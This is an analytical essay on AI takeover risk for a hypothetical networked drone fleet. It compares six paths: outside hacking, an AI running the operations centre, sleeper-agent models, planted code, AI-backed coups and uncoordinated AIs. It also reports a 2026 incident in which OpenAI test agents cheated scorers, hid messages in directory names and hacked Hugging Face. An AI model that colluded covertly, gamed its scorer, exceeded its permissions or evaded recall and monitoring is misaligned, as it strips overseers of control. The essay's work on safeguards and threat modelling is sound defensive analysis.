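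Centres might also rely on AI models to plan missions or watch for intruders, and buying the models from different companies would not make their mistakes independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Buying the best available model for each centre might therefore give less independence than buying weaker ones.

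*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The training data for some of the models may have included the answers to a few questions, which could distort these correlations.

None of these studies tested command centres or intrusions, so we can't tell from them whether 2 per cent is the right figure for a shared flaw, but they make a figure of zero hard to defend.

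### Random faults and chosen targets

Random tests can also mislead owners about the hub itself. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had one or two links and a few had many. They removed nodes and measured the network's diameter, the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

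Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random from the scale-free network did not change its diameter, because few paths crossed nearly all of the removed nodes. Removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled the diameter, and removing about 18 per cent in this way broke the network into isolated fragments. The evenly linked network held together until about 28 per cent of its nodes were gone, and it made little difference whether they were removed at random or starting with the best-connected.

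They found the same weakness in a map of the internet's 6,209 main subnetworks. Removing 2.5 per cent of them at random did not change the network's diameter, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it.

The imaginary fleet is more extreme than any of these because every drone depends on a single hub. Removing 5 per cent of its nodes at random would miss the hub 19 times out of 20, but an attacker needs to remove only the hub. A hub that has run for ten years without an accidental outage may therefore still fall to someone who looks for its weakest point. This means the owners can't estimate the model's 2 per cent from their maintenance records.

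Albert and colleagues studied the removal of nodes, however, and an AI that wants to seize the fleet needs to capture the hub and keep it running. Their result therefore applies more to disabling a fleet than to directing it. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, considers only the pattern of links, not what passes along them. The result on node removal does matter for recall, because in design A an AI that had already given the drones their targets could destroy the hub, leaving the owners nowhere to send the stop order from. Before the drones had their targets, the owners might want to destroy the hub themselves.

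### Attackers who adapt

The model treats the 2 per cent and the 80 per cent as fixed, like the odds of a storm, but a rogue AI would study the defences before acting. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this can spoil a calculation that looks sound. In their example, a terrorist can try attack A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or attack B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

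If the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work, he chooses B 60 per cent of the time and A otherwise. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending partly against both saves 576,000. A defender who used the right probabilities but overlooked the attacker's ability to do research would defend only against B, which is the worse plan.

The same thing can happen to design C. Suppose its separate stop path works 80 per cent of the time because each week it has a one-in-five chance of being out of order. An AI that holds the hub and can see the state of the stop path will wait for a week when the path is out of order. If it can wait for up to two weeks, the chance of getting such a week is 36 per cent, and design C's risk rises from 0.6 to about 0.9 per cent, worse than having no network. If it can wait ten weeks, the chance is 89 per cent, and the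 risk reaches 2.0 per cent, the same as design A's. The calculation leaves out the extra chance that each week of waiting gives the owners to find the AI.

Knowing more can also deter an attacker. In Brown and Cox's example, the chance of an attack is lowest when the terrorist can research both options, because he then sees that some attacks would fail. An AI that learned the stop path was reliable might never try to take the fleet, and design C would then be safer than the model implies.

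Because a defender often can't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend working with a range of probabilities and choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Suppose the owners are confident about the 1 per cent chance that the drones' own software goes wrong, but know only that the chance of losing the hub is between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Design B's risk is 0.8 per cent throughout that range, while design C's could reach 1.2 per cent and design A's 4.7 per cent. They should therefore choose design B. If they are equally unsure about the drones' software, the worst cases are 5.5 per cent for A, 4.0 for B and 2.0 for C, and they should choose design C.

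An alternative is adversarial risk analysis, which *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes as a guide to decisions against intelligent opponents. The defender assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, believes and can do, usually without knowing any of these. This is hard with human enemies and would be harder with a rogue AI. Nobody has observed one planning to seize an army, so the defender would largely have to guess its aims.

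The people who guard the fleet may also adapt. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security forces at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He reasoned that new guards may share the weaknesses of the old ones, that people may work less carefully when they expect others to cover for them, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three reasons. If the staff of design C trusted the stop path and watched the hub less closely, and this raised the chance of losing the hub above 3 per cent, they would be worse off than with no network.

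In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about numbers, but does not show that more guards bring no benefit. The same is true of adding stop paths. The model suggests only how much carelessness would cancel the gain from adding them.

### How much harm, and at what price

The model also counts every takeover as equally bad. An AI that holds the hub could coordinate all 10,000 drones, while an AI aboard the drones, with no centre to organise them, might use only 3,000. Multiplying each risk by the number of drones gives an expected 186 hostile drones a year under design A, 24 under B and 46 under C. By this measure C is almost twice as bad as B, although a takeover is less likely under C. C is better than B only if an AI aboard the drones could use more than about 6,700 of them.

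The model leaves out the harm done by false recalls. The earlier figures were 100 units of harm for a seizure and, for a false recall, 5 in peacetime or 60 in war. Suppose the separate stop path grounds the fleet by mistake once in 20 years. In peacetime, false recalls would then do an average of 0.25 units of harm a year. Adding the path to an existing network prevents 1.4 units of expected harm a year, so it is still worthwhile. Design C prevents only 0.2 units a year compared with design B, so false recalls cancel its advantage over having no network. In war, false recalls would do an average of 3 units of harm a year, more than the path prevents even compared with design A. If a seizure did 1,000 units of harm instead, the path would prevent 14 units a year compared with design A and would be worth having even in war.

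## How the answer changes with the kind of takeover

The calculations so far gave an AI two ways to turn the fleet against its owners. It could take the hub, or the drones' own software could go wrong. Each can happen by several routes, and a hub that hands everything to an intruder may be the owners' best defence against an AI already aboard the drones. Six kinds of takeover cover most of what researchers worry about:

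1. An outside AI breaks into the command network.
2. An AI that runs operations already holds the hub.
3. The same disloyal model flies every drone.
4. An AI plants code while engineers develop the drones.
5. An AI works through a human leader who stages a coup.
6. Many AIs act together with no centre.

### Forethought's four paths

Forethought's April 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. It describes four ways to do this with military AI, and an AI acting for itself could use the same ones.

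| Path | How someone gains control of the weapons | What a hub adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Armed forces deploy AI weapons that obey one leader even when the orders are illegal | One order reaches the whole fleet |
| Secret loyalties | A developer hides a loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, and the weapons still pass their tests | A way to signal every weapon at once |
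| Hacking | An attacker with far better cyber skills than anyone else disables some weapons and takes over others | One target in place of many |
| Secret build-out | AI designs and manufactures a private force without human workers who might report it | Nothing for the builder, although a break-in could ground the state's own drones |

Except for the secret build-out, these paths work only if armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Forethought also assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It acknowledges broad disagreement about when, or whether, such AI will arrive, but says many researchers and industry leaders find 5 or 10 years plausible. Its argument does not depend on a single company leading the field, on the country being a democracy, or on AI having the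 aims its engineers intended.

After two OpenAI models broke into AISI's simulated network, the hacking assumption looked closer to reality by late 2026 than the assumption about weapons.

According to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough for past coups where they could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a few would be a small share of most armies. In an army of 100,000, three battalions of 600 make up 1.8 per cent. The same share of the imaginary fleet is 180 drones, fewer than two launch sites hold. If so few drones were enough, control of any one of ten centres would be enough, and in that case the earlier model favoured a single hub.

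The condition about other forces may be harder for an AI to meet, though. According to Forethought, coup plotters often succeed by creating the impression that they have already won, which discourages opposition. Officers who would stay in barracks while another general took power might fight if they learned that an AI had taken it. An AI would then need a larger share of the forces, unless it hid behind a human or, as in the earlier example, used a stop order from the hub to ground its opponents.

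### An outside AI breaks in

An outside AI can take control of the 10,000 drones with one intrusion into the hub. The owners can concentrate their security staff there, but in the earlier model an ordinary recall had only a one-in-ten chance of working once an AI held the hub.

Separate centres are safer only if the AI usually fails to break into them. Suppose the AI is a far better hacker than before, with a 50 per cent chance of taking a well-guarded hub and a 70 per cent chance of taking each of ten thinly guarded centres. If the break-ins are independent, it has about an 85 per cent chance of taking at least six of the ten. The split fleet is then much easier to seize than the hub, even if the AI needs a majority of the centres.

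Forethought thinks a small group with exclusive access to the best AI might be able to attack this many systems at once, because it could find weaknesses in a wide variety of them before anyone else did. The weapons might also share weaknesses, because one leading AI project could design most of them in a hurry and reuse the same software. Dividing the fleet among more centres wouldn't help much against either danger.

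Removing the network altogether works better. In the earlier model, an AI had no chance of taking a fleet without a network. That slightly understates the risk, because an AI could imitate a general's voice and telephone the launch sites. If a fifth of the 100 crews believed the call, the AI would get 2,000 drones. But it would have to fool people at each site, and any of the other 80 crews could raise the alarm.

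A central hub makes seizure easier for an outside AI if the AI needs a large share of the drones and the owners could defend most of the separate centres they would otherwise use. If the AI needs only a small share, ten weakly guarded centres are worse than one well-guarded hub, although a fleet with no network is still safer than either.

### An AI that already runs the operations centre

An AI that plans the fleet's missions doesn't have to break in. Carl Shulman describes this situation in his interview with Patel. In his scenario, AI systems whose training has left them with aims of their own quietly take over the servers they run on, either by hacking or by leaving weaknesses in software that engineers ask them to write. The programs that train, monitor and restrict them run on the same kinds of computers, so the AI systems can then alter those programs too. Meanwhile, countries that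 fear falling behind their rivals keep adding robots and automated weapons.

Shulman thinks people may lose as soon as the AI systems can alter those programs, long before a weapon moves, even though everything afterwards can look like success.

The hub helps the attacker more in this kind of takeover than in any of the other five. The AI would control the drones, the commanders' screens and the channel that carries the recall order.

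The owners can attack the hub. Shulman points out that people could still physically destroy the servers until the AI either had infrastructure that worked without humans or controlled human society. The owners can cut the power in minutes if the fleet's AI runs in one building, but if copies run at 100 centres, they have to find and shut down all of them. But cutting the hub's power also cuts the path for recalling the fleet. Shulman adds that an AI able to threaten mass death with a biological weapon might deter a government from touching the servers.

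In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues, without testing the claim, that a sufficiently advanced AI with military capabilities might be impossible to recall because it could protect itself with distributed backups. But the owners could regain control of the weapons without recalling the AI. If they retake the hub and replace the drones' keys, any copies of the AI on other computers lose their link to the drones.

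Waiting can give the AI control of more units, but it also gives overseers more time to discover it. Shulman says that some AIs might act early for fear of being discovered or replaced by newer models. Suppose a country has 5,000 crewed units and 2,000 networked drones, and adds about 667 drones a month until it has 10,000 after a year. An AI in the hub that needs a majority of the units has to wait five months, when there will be about 5,300 drones. If its overseers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month, it has a 23 per cent chance of being discovered before it can act. If the country had only 1,500 crewed units, the AI would already have a majority and could act at once.

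Patel objects to Shulman's account on behalf of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares the problem to chess, where a player who is sure to lose to a program still can't describe how it will win. Shulman replies that people can describe how strong players build up an advantage, and that if an event is likely, it should be easy to sketch rough versions of it. His sketch is coherent, which makes the event plausible, but it gives no probability.

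Separate centres would help only if they did not all use the same AI. If all 100 centres bought the same planning tool, its AI would control the whole fleet even without a hub. Assuming they would have bought different tools, or none, the hub makes this kind of seizure easier. The hub would make it harder if every separate centre used the same AI anyway and only the networked fleet had a way to watch and stop its drones that did not depend on that AI.

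### The same disloyal model in every drone

One company might supply the AI model that flies all 10,000 drones. That model might pursue an aim of its own, or someone might have trained it to secretly obey a particular person or group.

Forethought cites experiments that produced "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 it judged such deception still basic and easy to discover, but expected more advanced AI to hide a loyalty far better. Testers would then need tools as good as those of the model's builders, and a company well ahead of its rivals might be the only one with them.

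The model is already in the drones, so it doesn't need the hub to get into them. A hub would help it coordinate by letting it send the drones a time and targets. But a preset date is a simpler trigger that needs no network, because every drone has a clock and 10,000 drones could attack at once. They would attack targets chosen long before, and couldn't adjust if the owners had moved their forces or locked the containers.

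The owners gain more from the hub. They still hold the operations centre, so they can send a recall to every drone at once. In the earlier model, this had an 80 per cent chance of working, compared with 20 per cent for crews with telephones and tools. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch that engineers code directly, so that shutting down doesn't depend on a neural network responding correctly in an unfamiliar situation. That is especially important here because the neural network has turned against its owners.

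A recall might also reach only some of the drones. If 8,000 obey, the other 2,000 keep flying. That is a fifth of the fleet, too few for an AI that needs a majority but enough for one that could succeed with the equivalent of a few battalions.

The hub therefore makes this takeover harder, as long as the model does not control the receiver that accepts stop orders. If it does, or if the drones fly without antennas as the Molniya did, the owners cannot use the hub to stop the drones in the air.

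### Code planted during development

An AI that helps to write the drones' software could corrupt much more than the model that flies them. In Shulman's scenario, the AI systems that design new weapons make those weapons vulnerable "from the bottom up". The AI might corrupt the program that checks signatures, the receiver for stop orders, and the tools that engineers use to build and test everything else. The corrupted code would then stay inactive until the AI had a use for it.

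Patel offers a human precedent. He recalls that Ken Thompson, who co-developed the Unix operating system, revealed on receiving the Turing Award that he had given himself a hidden login to all Unix machines. Patel admits that he doesn't remember the exact details, but if his account is right, someone who builds a widely used system can hide a way into every copy. It doesn't show that an AI could do the same while armed forces and rival companies were looking for such hidden access.

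In Forethought's fictional example of how such a secret could spread, the head of a national AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them hide a loyalty to him in every new generation of AI. No outside organisation can detect this loyalty. The armed forces end up with drones, tanks and communication networks that all obey him. An AI with its own aims could take his place.

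Splitting the fleet among 100 centres would not protect it from code that the manufacturer installs in every drone, but using several manufacturers might help. If three companies each build a third of the drones and the AI has corrupted one of them, it holds about 3,300 drones. Forethought warns that this protection disappears if all the companies rely on AI from a single project, because the AI could then corrupt every drone through that project.

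A network can make planted code either less or more likely to survive. Suppose engineers replace a random quarter of the flight software every year. Planted code would then have a 42 per cent chance of lasting three years. If overnight updates led them to replace half of it every year, the chance would fall to about 13 per cent. But if the AI still works for the manufacturer, it can plant the code again in each new version, and the updates will deliver it to every drone.

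Once the code is active, the hub probably helps the AI more than the owners. It carries the AI's new orders to the drones and returns their positions and camera images. The owners can send a recall order, but it depends on a receiver that the AI may have corrupted years earlier, and a clean update has to be installed by the drone's existing software. Crews could reload the software by hand, but they don't need a network for that.

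On balance, the hub makes this takeover slightly easier. It adds little to the original corruption, which happens at the factory, but it gives the AI live control afterwards. The hub would make the takeover harder if a separate team had built and checked the stop receiver with tools the AI had never touched, because the case would then resemble a fleet with a disloyal model and a working off-switch.

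### A human leader stages the coup

A head of state or general who controls the hub already has valid keys. If the drones obey that person, the plotter doesn't need to hack anything and also controls the recall order. Forethought describes this as a flawed command structure. It thinks governments might allow one because the head of state often legally commands the armed forces, a crisis might rush deployment, and people may not trust AI weapons to judge for themselves which orders are illegal.

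When soldiers operate the weapons, a plotter has to recruit them. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

The imaginary fleet shows how much that obstacle can matter. Suppose 100 commanders hold 100 drones each, and a plotter needs 30 commanders to join. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing, independently of the others, the chance that at least 30 are willing is about one in 40 million. If the plotter needs only ten, the chance is about 55 per cent, but the plotter still has to find out who they are. If the plotter asks all 100 and 90 refuse, and each who refuses has only a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 per cent.

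The calculation overstates the protection because commanders watch one another. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that they come to believe the coup has already won, and that 60 per cent of them join if they do. The chance of getting 30 commanders then rises from one in 40 million to about 5 per cent. AI could help to create that belief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel use the same AI adviser, and officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Separate command then fails because of the shared adviser, even though no weapon is on a network.

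Forethought also warns that plotters may unknowingly use AI that only pretends to share their aims. Such a coup might succeed until the AI systems took power from the people they had helped. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local groups did most of the fighting and the Spaniards later subjugated them as well. An AI could also offer weaker countries or factions technology in return for robots or server farms.

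The hub makes seizure much easier for a rogue AI that can win over or deceive a leader, because the AI has to steer only one person instead of persuading dozens of commanders. This assumes that the leader controls both start and stop orders. If a court, a parliament or a rival commander could halt the fleet, and the leader couldn't override them, a coup through the hub would be easier to stop than one by scattered units.

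### Many AIs and no centre

In the last kind of takeover, many AI systems, on different computers or in different weapons, find one another and cooperate with no commander directing them. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI agents that a state builds to plan and carry out its cyberattacks, and then loses control of, would be harder to stop than physical weapons.

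A rogue weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single one has been compared to an industrial accident. Software needs none of these, and an agent could copy itself to computers around the world, or store pieces of itself on many machines, with spare copies of each piece. No single raid or severed cable would then be enough to stop it, and defenders could never be sure they had found all of it.

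They concede that running one large model in pieces over slow, unreliable connections is hard, and that there was no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They also answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised by pointing to the 2017 computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya. These were only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt, yet together they did more than $14 billion of damage. But the worms disabled computers, whereas an AI that wanted to use an army would have to direct it.

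Ten thousand armed drones can make one attack without resupply, and that attack would be far worse than an industrial accident. The drones would then be gone, and the AI would need factories, crews and warheads to attack again. In Shulman's scenario, AI systems already run the factories, so this limit would disappear.

The best real example of AI agents cooperating without permission is the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated the hack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

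OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in activity aimed at Hugging Face. The agents, running with reduced safeguards, were being tested on whether they could find and exploit software weaknesses. Many thought their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. A security manager quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* put the number of impossible tasks at roughly 200. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them, and another later used them to run its own code on several of the company's servers.

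The agents made contact through Artifactory, a server OpenAI provided for installing software. They began leaving notes there during training runs in May. OpenAI took the compromised server offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July agents started hiding messages in its directory names. More than 50 agents found these messages within hours.

The agents had no appointed centre, but they shared one meeting place, and something like a hierarchy developed there. One agent issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed work on to others, and Shivam reports that in a sample of 30 agents' records, nine had received work that traced back to it. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. Removing that agent would have disrupted the group but probably not ended its work, whereas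 removing the drone fleet's only hub would leave nobody able to send orders.

The kind of server involved is the most worrying detail for weapons, because the drone fleet's update server does the same job as Artifactory. Every drone fetches software from it, so AI models aboard the drones might use it to leave one another messages, even if the designers had given them no way to communicate. Shulman had predicted that AIs could hide messages in web pages and scientific papers, and directory names are an equally ordinary place to hide them.

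Much of the incident doesn't carry over to a drone fleet, however. The agents were taking the same test, with the same reason to cheat, on computers that belonged to one company. They needed only computing time, whereas drones also need batteries and warheads, and they were trying to score points, not seize power. Although 700 of the 1,200 agents joined in, that doesn't mean 58 per cent of a drone fleet would.

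The investigation also had limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to read the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra is an experienced researcher, but she offered the figure as an impression rather than a calculation.

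Dividing command gives little protection if the cooperating AIs run on the drones or at 100 separate command centres. The earlier calculations assumed that each centre is captured independently, but these AIs would act together. Suppose the AIs at 60 centres agree to launch on the same morning. They would control 6,000 drones without breaking into anything, and commanders would have to work out which 60 centres were involved. With a central hub, commanders could send one order to the whole fleet without that search, as long as the AIs didn't control the hub too.

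If the AIs are outside the fleet and trying to get in, the hub is a liability, because its owners can't destroy the attackers after repelling them, so the attackers can try again. Suppose a dispersed group makes one attempt on the hub each month, with a 2 per cent chance of success each time. Over a year, its chance of getting in at least once is about 21 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for an AI that gets only one try.

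On balance, the hub probably makes a takeover without a centre harder, because in the case that sets it apart, AIs already have weapons and the hub lets a recall reach them all. This is the least certain of the six verdicts. OpenAI has since promised to isolate its test environments better and to pause activity when staff can't quickly resolve a security alert, according to TechCentral.ie. The owners of a drone fleet would need to do the same with the server that updates their drones.

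### The six verdicts

Each verdict compares the networked fleet with the same drones under separate command.

| Kind of takeover | Effect of the hub on seizure | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside AI breaks in | Easier | The AI needs so few drones that one weakly guarded centre would be enough |
| An AI already runs the operations centre | Much easier | Every separate centre would use the same AI anyway, and only the networked fleet has a way to watch and stop its drones that the AI can't touch |
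| The same disloyal model flies every drone | Harder | The model controls the receiver for stop orders, or the drones fly without antennas |
| An AI plants code during development | Slightly easier | A separate team built the stop receiver with tools the AI never touched |
| An AI works through a human leader | Much easier | Someone else can halt the fleet, and the leader can't override them |
| Many AIs cooperate with no centre | Probably harder | The AIs can control the hub's servers or block the recall |

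## Command designs that change the balance

In five of the six kinds of takeover, networked central command makes seizure easier or harder depending on whether the attacker can block a stop order. Designers can make blocking harder, and can also limit how many drones an intruder gets before a stop order is needed. Five designs do one or both, and all five make the fleet somewhat harder to use in war.

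### A receiver that listens only for "stop"

A stop-only channel protects the fleet best when it shares almost nothing with the drones' other equipment. Suppose each of the 10,000 drones carries an extra receiver with its own antenna, battery and chip. The update server can't reach the chip, and the drone's flight computer can't write to it. A stop office in another building, with its own staff and transmitter, holds a separate code for each drone, as Frankel proposed for missiles. When the right code arrives, the receiver does this:

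1. It opens a switch in the warhead's firing circuit, so the warhead cannot explode.
2. It tells the flight computer to land the drone.
3. If the drone is still flying a minute later, it cuts power to the motors.

Step 3 is for cases where an AI has corrupted the flight computer and the drone does not land when instructed. The drone may then fall on somebody, but it would do far less harm without a live warhead.

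Separate codes take longer to send than one shared code. If each code is 128 bits, the full set is 1.28 million bits, which a modest radio link carrying 9,600 bits a second would send in a little over two minutes. About 220 more drones would take off in that time, and the office could reach them by repeating the broadcast.

Controlling the operations centre or the update server gives an AI no access to this receiver. In the earlier model, such a path had to work more than about 70 per cent of the time against an AI in the hub to be better than having no network. The receiver also suits drones that keep radio silence, because it never transmits and so can't reveal their position.

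A rogue AI could still try to jam the stop signal by using the hijacked fleet's 10,000 radios to broadcast noise on the same frequency. Engineers can prevent this by choosing a frequency on which the drones' main radios can't transmit.

The worst failures would start at the factory, where one planted flaw could disable both the flight computer and the stop receiver if the same supplier builds them with the same AI design tools. The owners would also have to test the receivers regularly, as with any recall order, which would reduce flying time.

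### Authority that runs out

A stop order may not reach the drones, so engineers can make the drones' authority to attack expire unless someone renews it. Nuclear bombers in the 1950s worked this way at their failsafe points, where crews who heard nothing did not attack.

In the imaginary fleet, a renewal office could send each launch site a signed message every five minutes that permits launches for the next ten. If the messages stop, the containers lock when the last permission expires. If an AI started launching 100 drones a minute across the fleet just after a renewal, and the office immediately stopped sending messages, 1,000 drones would leave before the containers locked. If each renewal lasted 30 minutes, 3,000 would leave.

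The owners could also make authority expire in flight, so that a drone disarms and lands when its permission runs out. This protects more people but gives the enemy more opportunities to interfere. The table uses the same city, an hour's flight away, and assumes that the AI launches just after the last renewal.

| How long each renewal lasts | Drones that hit the city | How long an enemy must jam the radio to disarm drones in flight |
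|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | Up to 1 hour |
| 90 minutes | 3,000 | Up to 90 minutes |
| 2 hours | 6,000 | Up to 2 hours |
| 3 hours | 10,000 | Up to 3 hours |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more human control over weapons, concedes that jamming is the strongest military argument for autonomy, because an autonomous weapon keeps working when it loses its link and one that depends on the link does not. It adds that jamming also makes the risk of unintended attacks highest, because nobody can recall the weapon. Applying expiry only to launches avoids much of the disruption from jamming, since renewals can reach parked containers by buried cable, which an enemy has to cut site by site.

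Even without jamming, expiry has a weakness, because somebody has to decide to stop renewing. An AI may take control of a computer that renews automatically, and an officer who has to press a button every five minutes will soon press it without thinking.

A better version limits the number of launches as well as the time. If the day's work is 200 drones watching the coast, the office permits 200 launches until noon. An AI that took the hub that morning could misuse only those 200, even if nobody noticed the break-in. But in a major war, commanders would ask for permission to launch everything, so the protection would shrink when the most drones were charged and armed.

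The renewal office needs its own keys for the same reason the stop office does. Each site also needs a clock that the update server and false satellite-navigation signals can't reset. Otherwise an AI could keep an old permission valid forever.

### More approvals to start than to stop

Suppose five officers hold keys to a drone fleet. The drones could use Blakley and Shamir's method of splitting a secret to require several officers to approve a large attack but only one or two to halt it. The table uses two invented figures, a 70 per cent chance that each officer is reachable in war and a 10 per cent chance that an AI or an enemy deceives each one. It also assumes that these chances are independent from one officer to the next.

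| How many of the five must agree | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that an attacker deceives enough of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two | 97% | 8.1% |
| Three | 84% | 0.9% |

Requiring three officers for a start order cuts an attacker's chance of success from 10 per cent with a single commander to about 0.9 per cent. But about one legitimate order in six would then fail because too few officers could be found.

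If any one of the five officers could stop the fleet, an enemy would have a 41 per cent chance of fooling at least one of them into grounding the drones. Requiring two officers reduces this to about 8 per cent and still leaves a 97 per cent chance of finding enough of them to stop the fleet. On these figures, requiring three officers to start and two to stop is a reasonable compromise.

The officers must also see what they are approving. If an AI controls their screens, it can show them an order for a patrol while they sign an order for an attack. Each officer therefore needs a separate device that displays the order itself and signs only what it displays. If all five rely on the same AI adviser, their mistakes are not independent, and the small numbers in the last column no longer hold.

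Delays can support approvals, but not every delay protects against seizure. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. This would give people time to think, but it would do little against an AI that forged the approvals. One honest operator would need nearly 14 hours to make 10,000 such decisions, while the AI could run all the delays at the same time and have the whole fleet ready in five seconds.

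### Dividing the power to start

Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments should buy such systems from several suppliers. Its later article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, suggests capping the autonomous force that any one human can command and geofencing weapons, which means confining them to a permitted area.

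The owners can let several centres give start orders while one office gives stop orders. Ten centres could each command 1,000 drones, while the stop office could halt all 10,000. In the earlier model, an AI had a 7.0 per cent chance of taking at least three of ten thinly guarded centres. If the stop office then succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the risk falls to 1.4 per cent. A single hub with the same stop office has a risk of 0.4 per cent, so it is safer if the AI needs only three centres' worth of drones. If the AI needs six centres, the divided fleet's risk is about 0.003 per cent, but a 2 per cent chance of a flaw shared by all the centres would raise it to the hub's 0.4 per cent.

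A limit on numbers can also fail to restrict how much force can reach the places a takeover depends on. If nine of the ten centres command drones on distant borders, whoever holds the tenth has the only fleet within range of the capital.

#### What rival armies have done

Rulers have divided their armed forces for centuries because they feared their own officers. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the political scientist James Quinlivan studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, where rulers had built up armed forces parallel to the regular army. He observed that a parallel force only needs to be able to fight disloyal units near the places that matter most, such as the capital, rather than defeat the whole army. The study helps explain how such regimes worked, but it covers only three, all of which had survived for decades, so it doesn't show how often the same methods failed elsewhere.

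The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested the idea more widely in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on the security forces of 110 countries over about 50 years and case studies of coup attempts. Where rulers balanced the army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias, coup attempts were less likely to succeed. But regular soldiers resented the new forces, which could provoke coup attempts. The rivalry could also prolong the fighting and turn a coup into a civil war.

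This is good evidence that a divided force can be harder to take over, though rulers choose when to create such forces, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The evidence applies only partly to drones, because they lack the motives to resist that the guards and militias in De Bruin's cases had. A drone fleet's protection depends instead on the officers who command it and on whether its software is really different from its rival's. Human refusal can still matter. Forethought notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which it thinks probably prevented something worse.

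The danger of fighting does carry over to drones divided among command centres. Suppose an AI takes two of ten centres, and with them 2,000 of the country's 10,000 drones. If the other eight centres have to shoot those drones down and lose one of their own for each, the country loses 4,000 drones, 40 per cent of its fleet, in a battle over its own territory. An AI could also start such a battle without taking any centre, by convincing each of two centres that the other had been hijacked. A stop office that can reach the hijacked drones makes most of this fighting unnecessary.

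#### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents*, his 1984 book on failures in nuclear plants and other risky technologies, why it is hard to decide where authority should lie. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to improvise, so the system needs central authority and people who carry out drilled responses at once. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and act. A system with both features needs both kinds of authority, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide them together.

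The imaginary fleet has both features, since it can launch 10,000 drones in 100 minutes and its software, radios and crews can fail in combinations that nobody has tested. Having a central office give stop orders while local sites give start orders partly solves this, because "stop" is simple and means the same thing everywhere. Deciding whether to send it is harder, because the central office sees the whole fleet but relies on the crews at the sites to report whether a launch looks wrong.

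Perrow's argument also applies to the safeguards. Every new receiver, timer or approval is another part that can interact badly with the rest. If a cable fault locks ten sites, the stop office may mistake the lockout for the start of a takeover and ground the other ninety. Perrow was writing about accidents, but an intelligent attacker would look for such combinations on purpose.

### A switch at the launch site

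The simplest design is a mechanical switch at each launch site that cuts power to the launchers and leaves the container lids shut. It has no software, so an AI can't corrupt it through an update. It works whether the danger comes from the hub, the model that flies the drones or code planted years ago.

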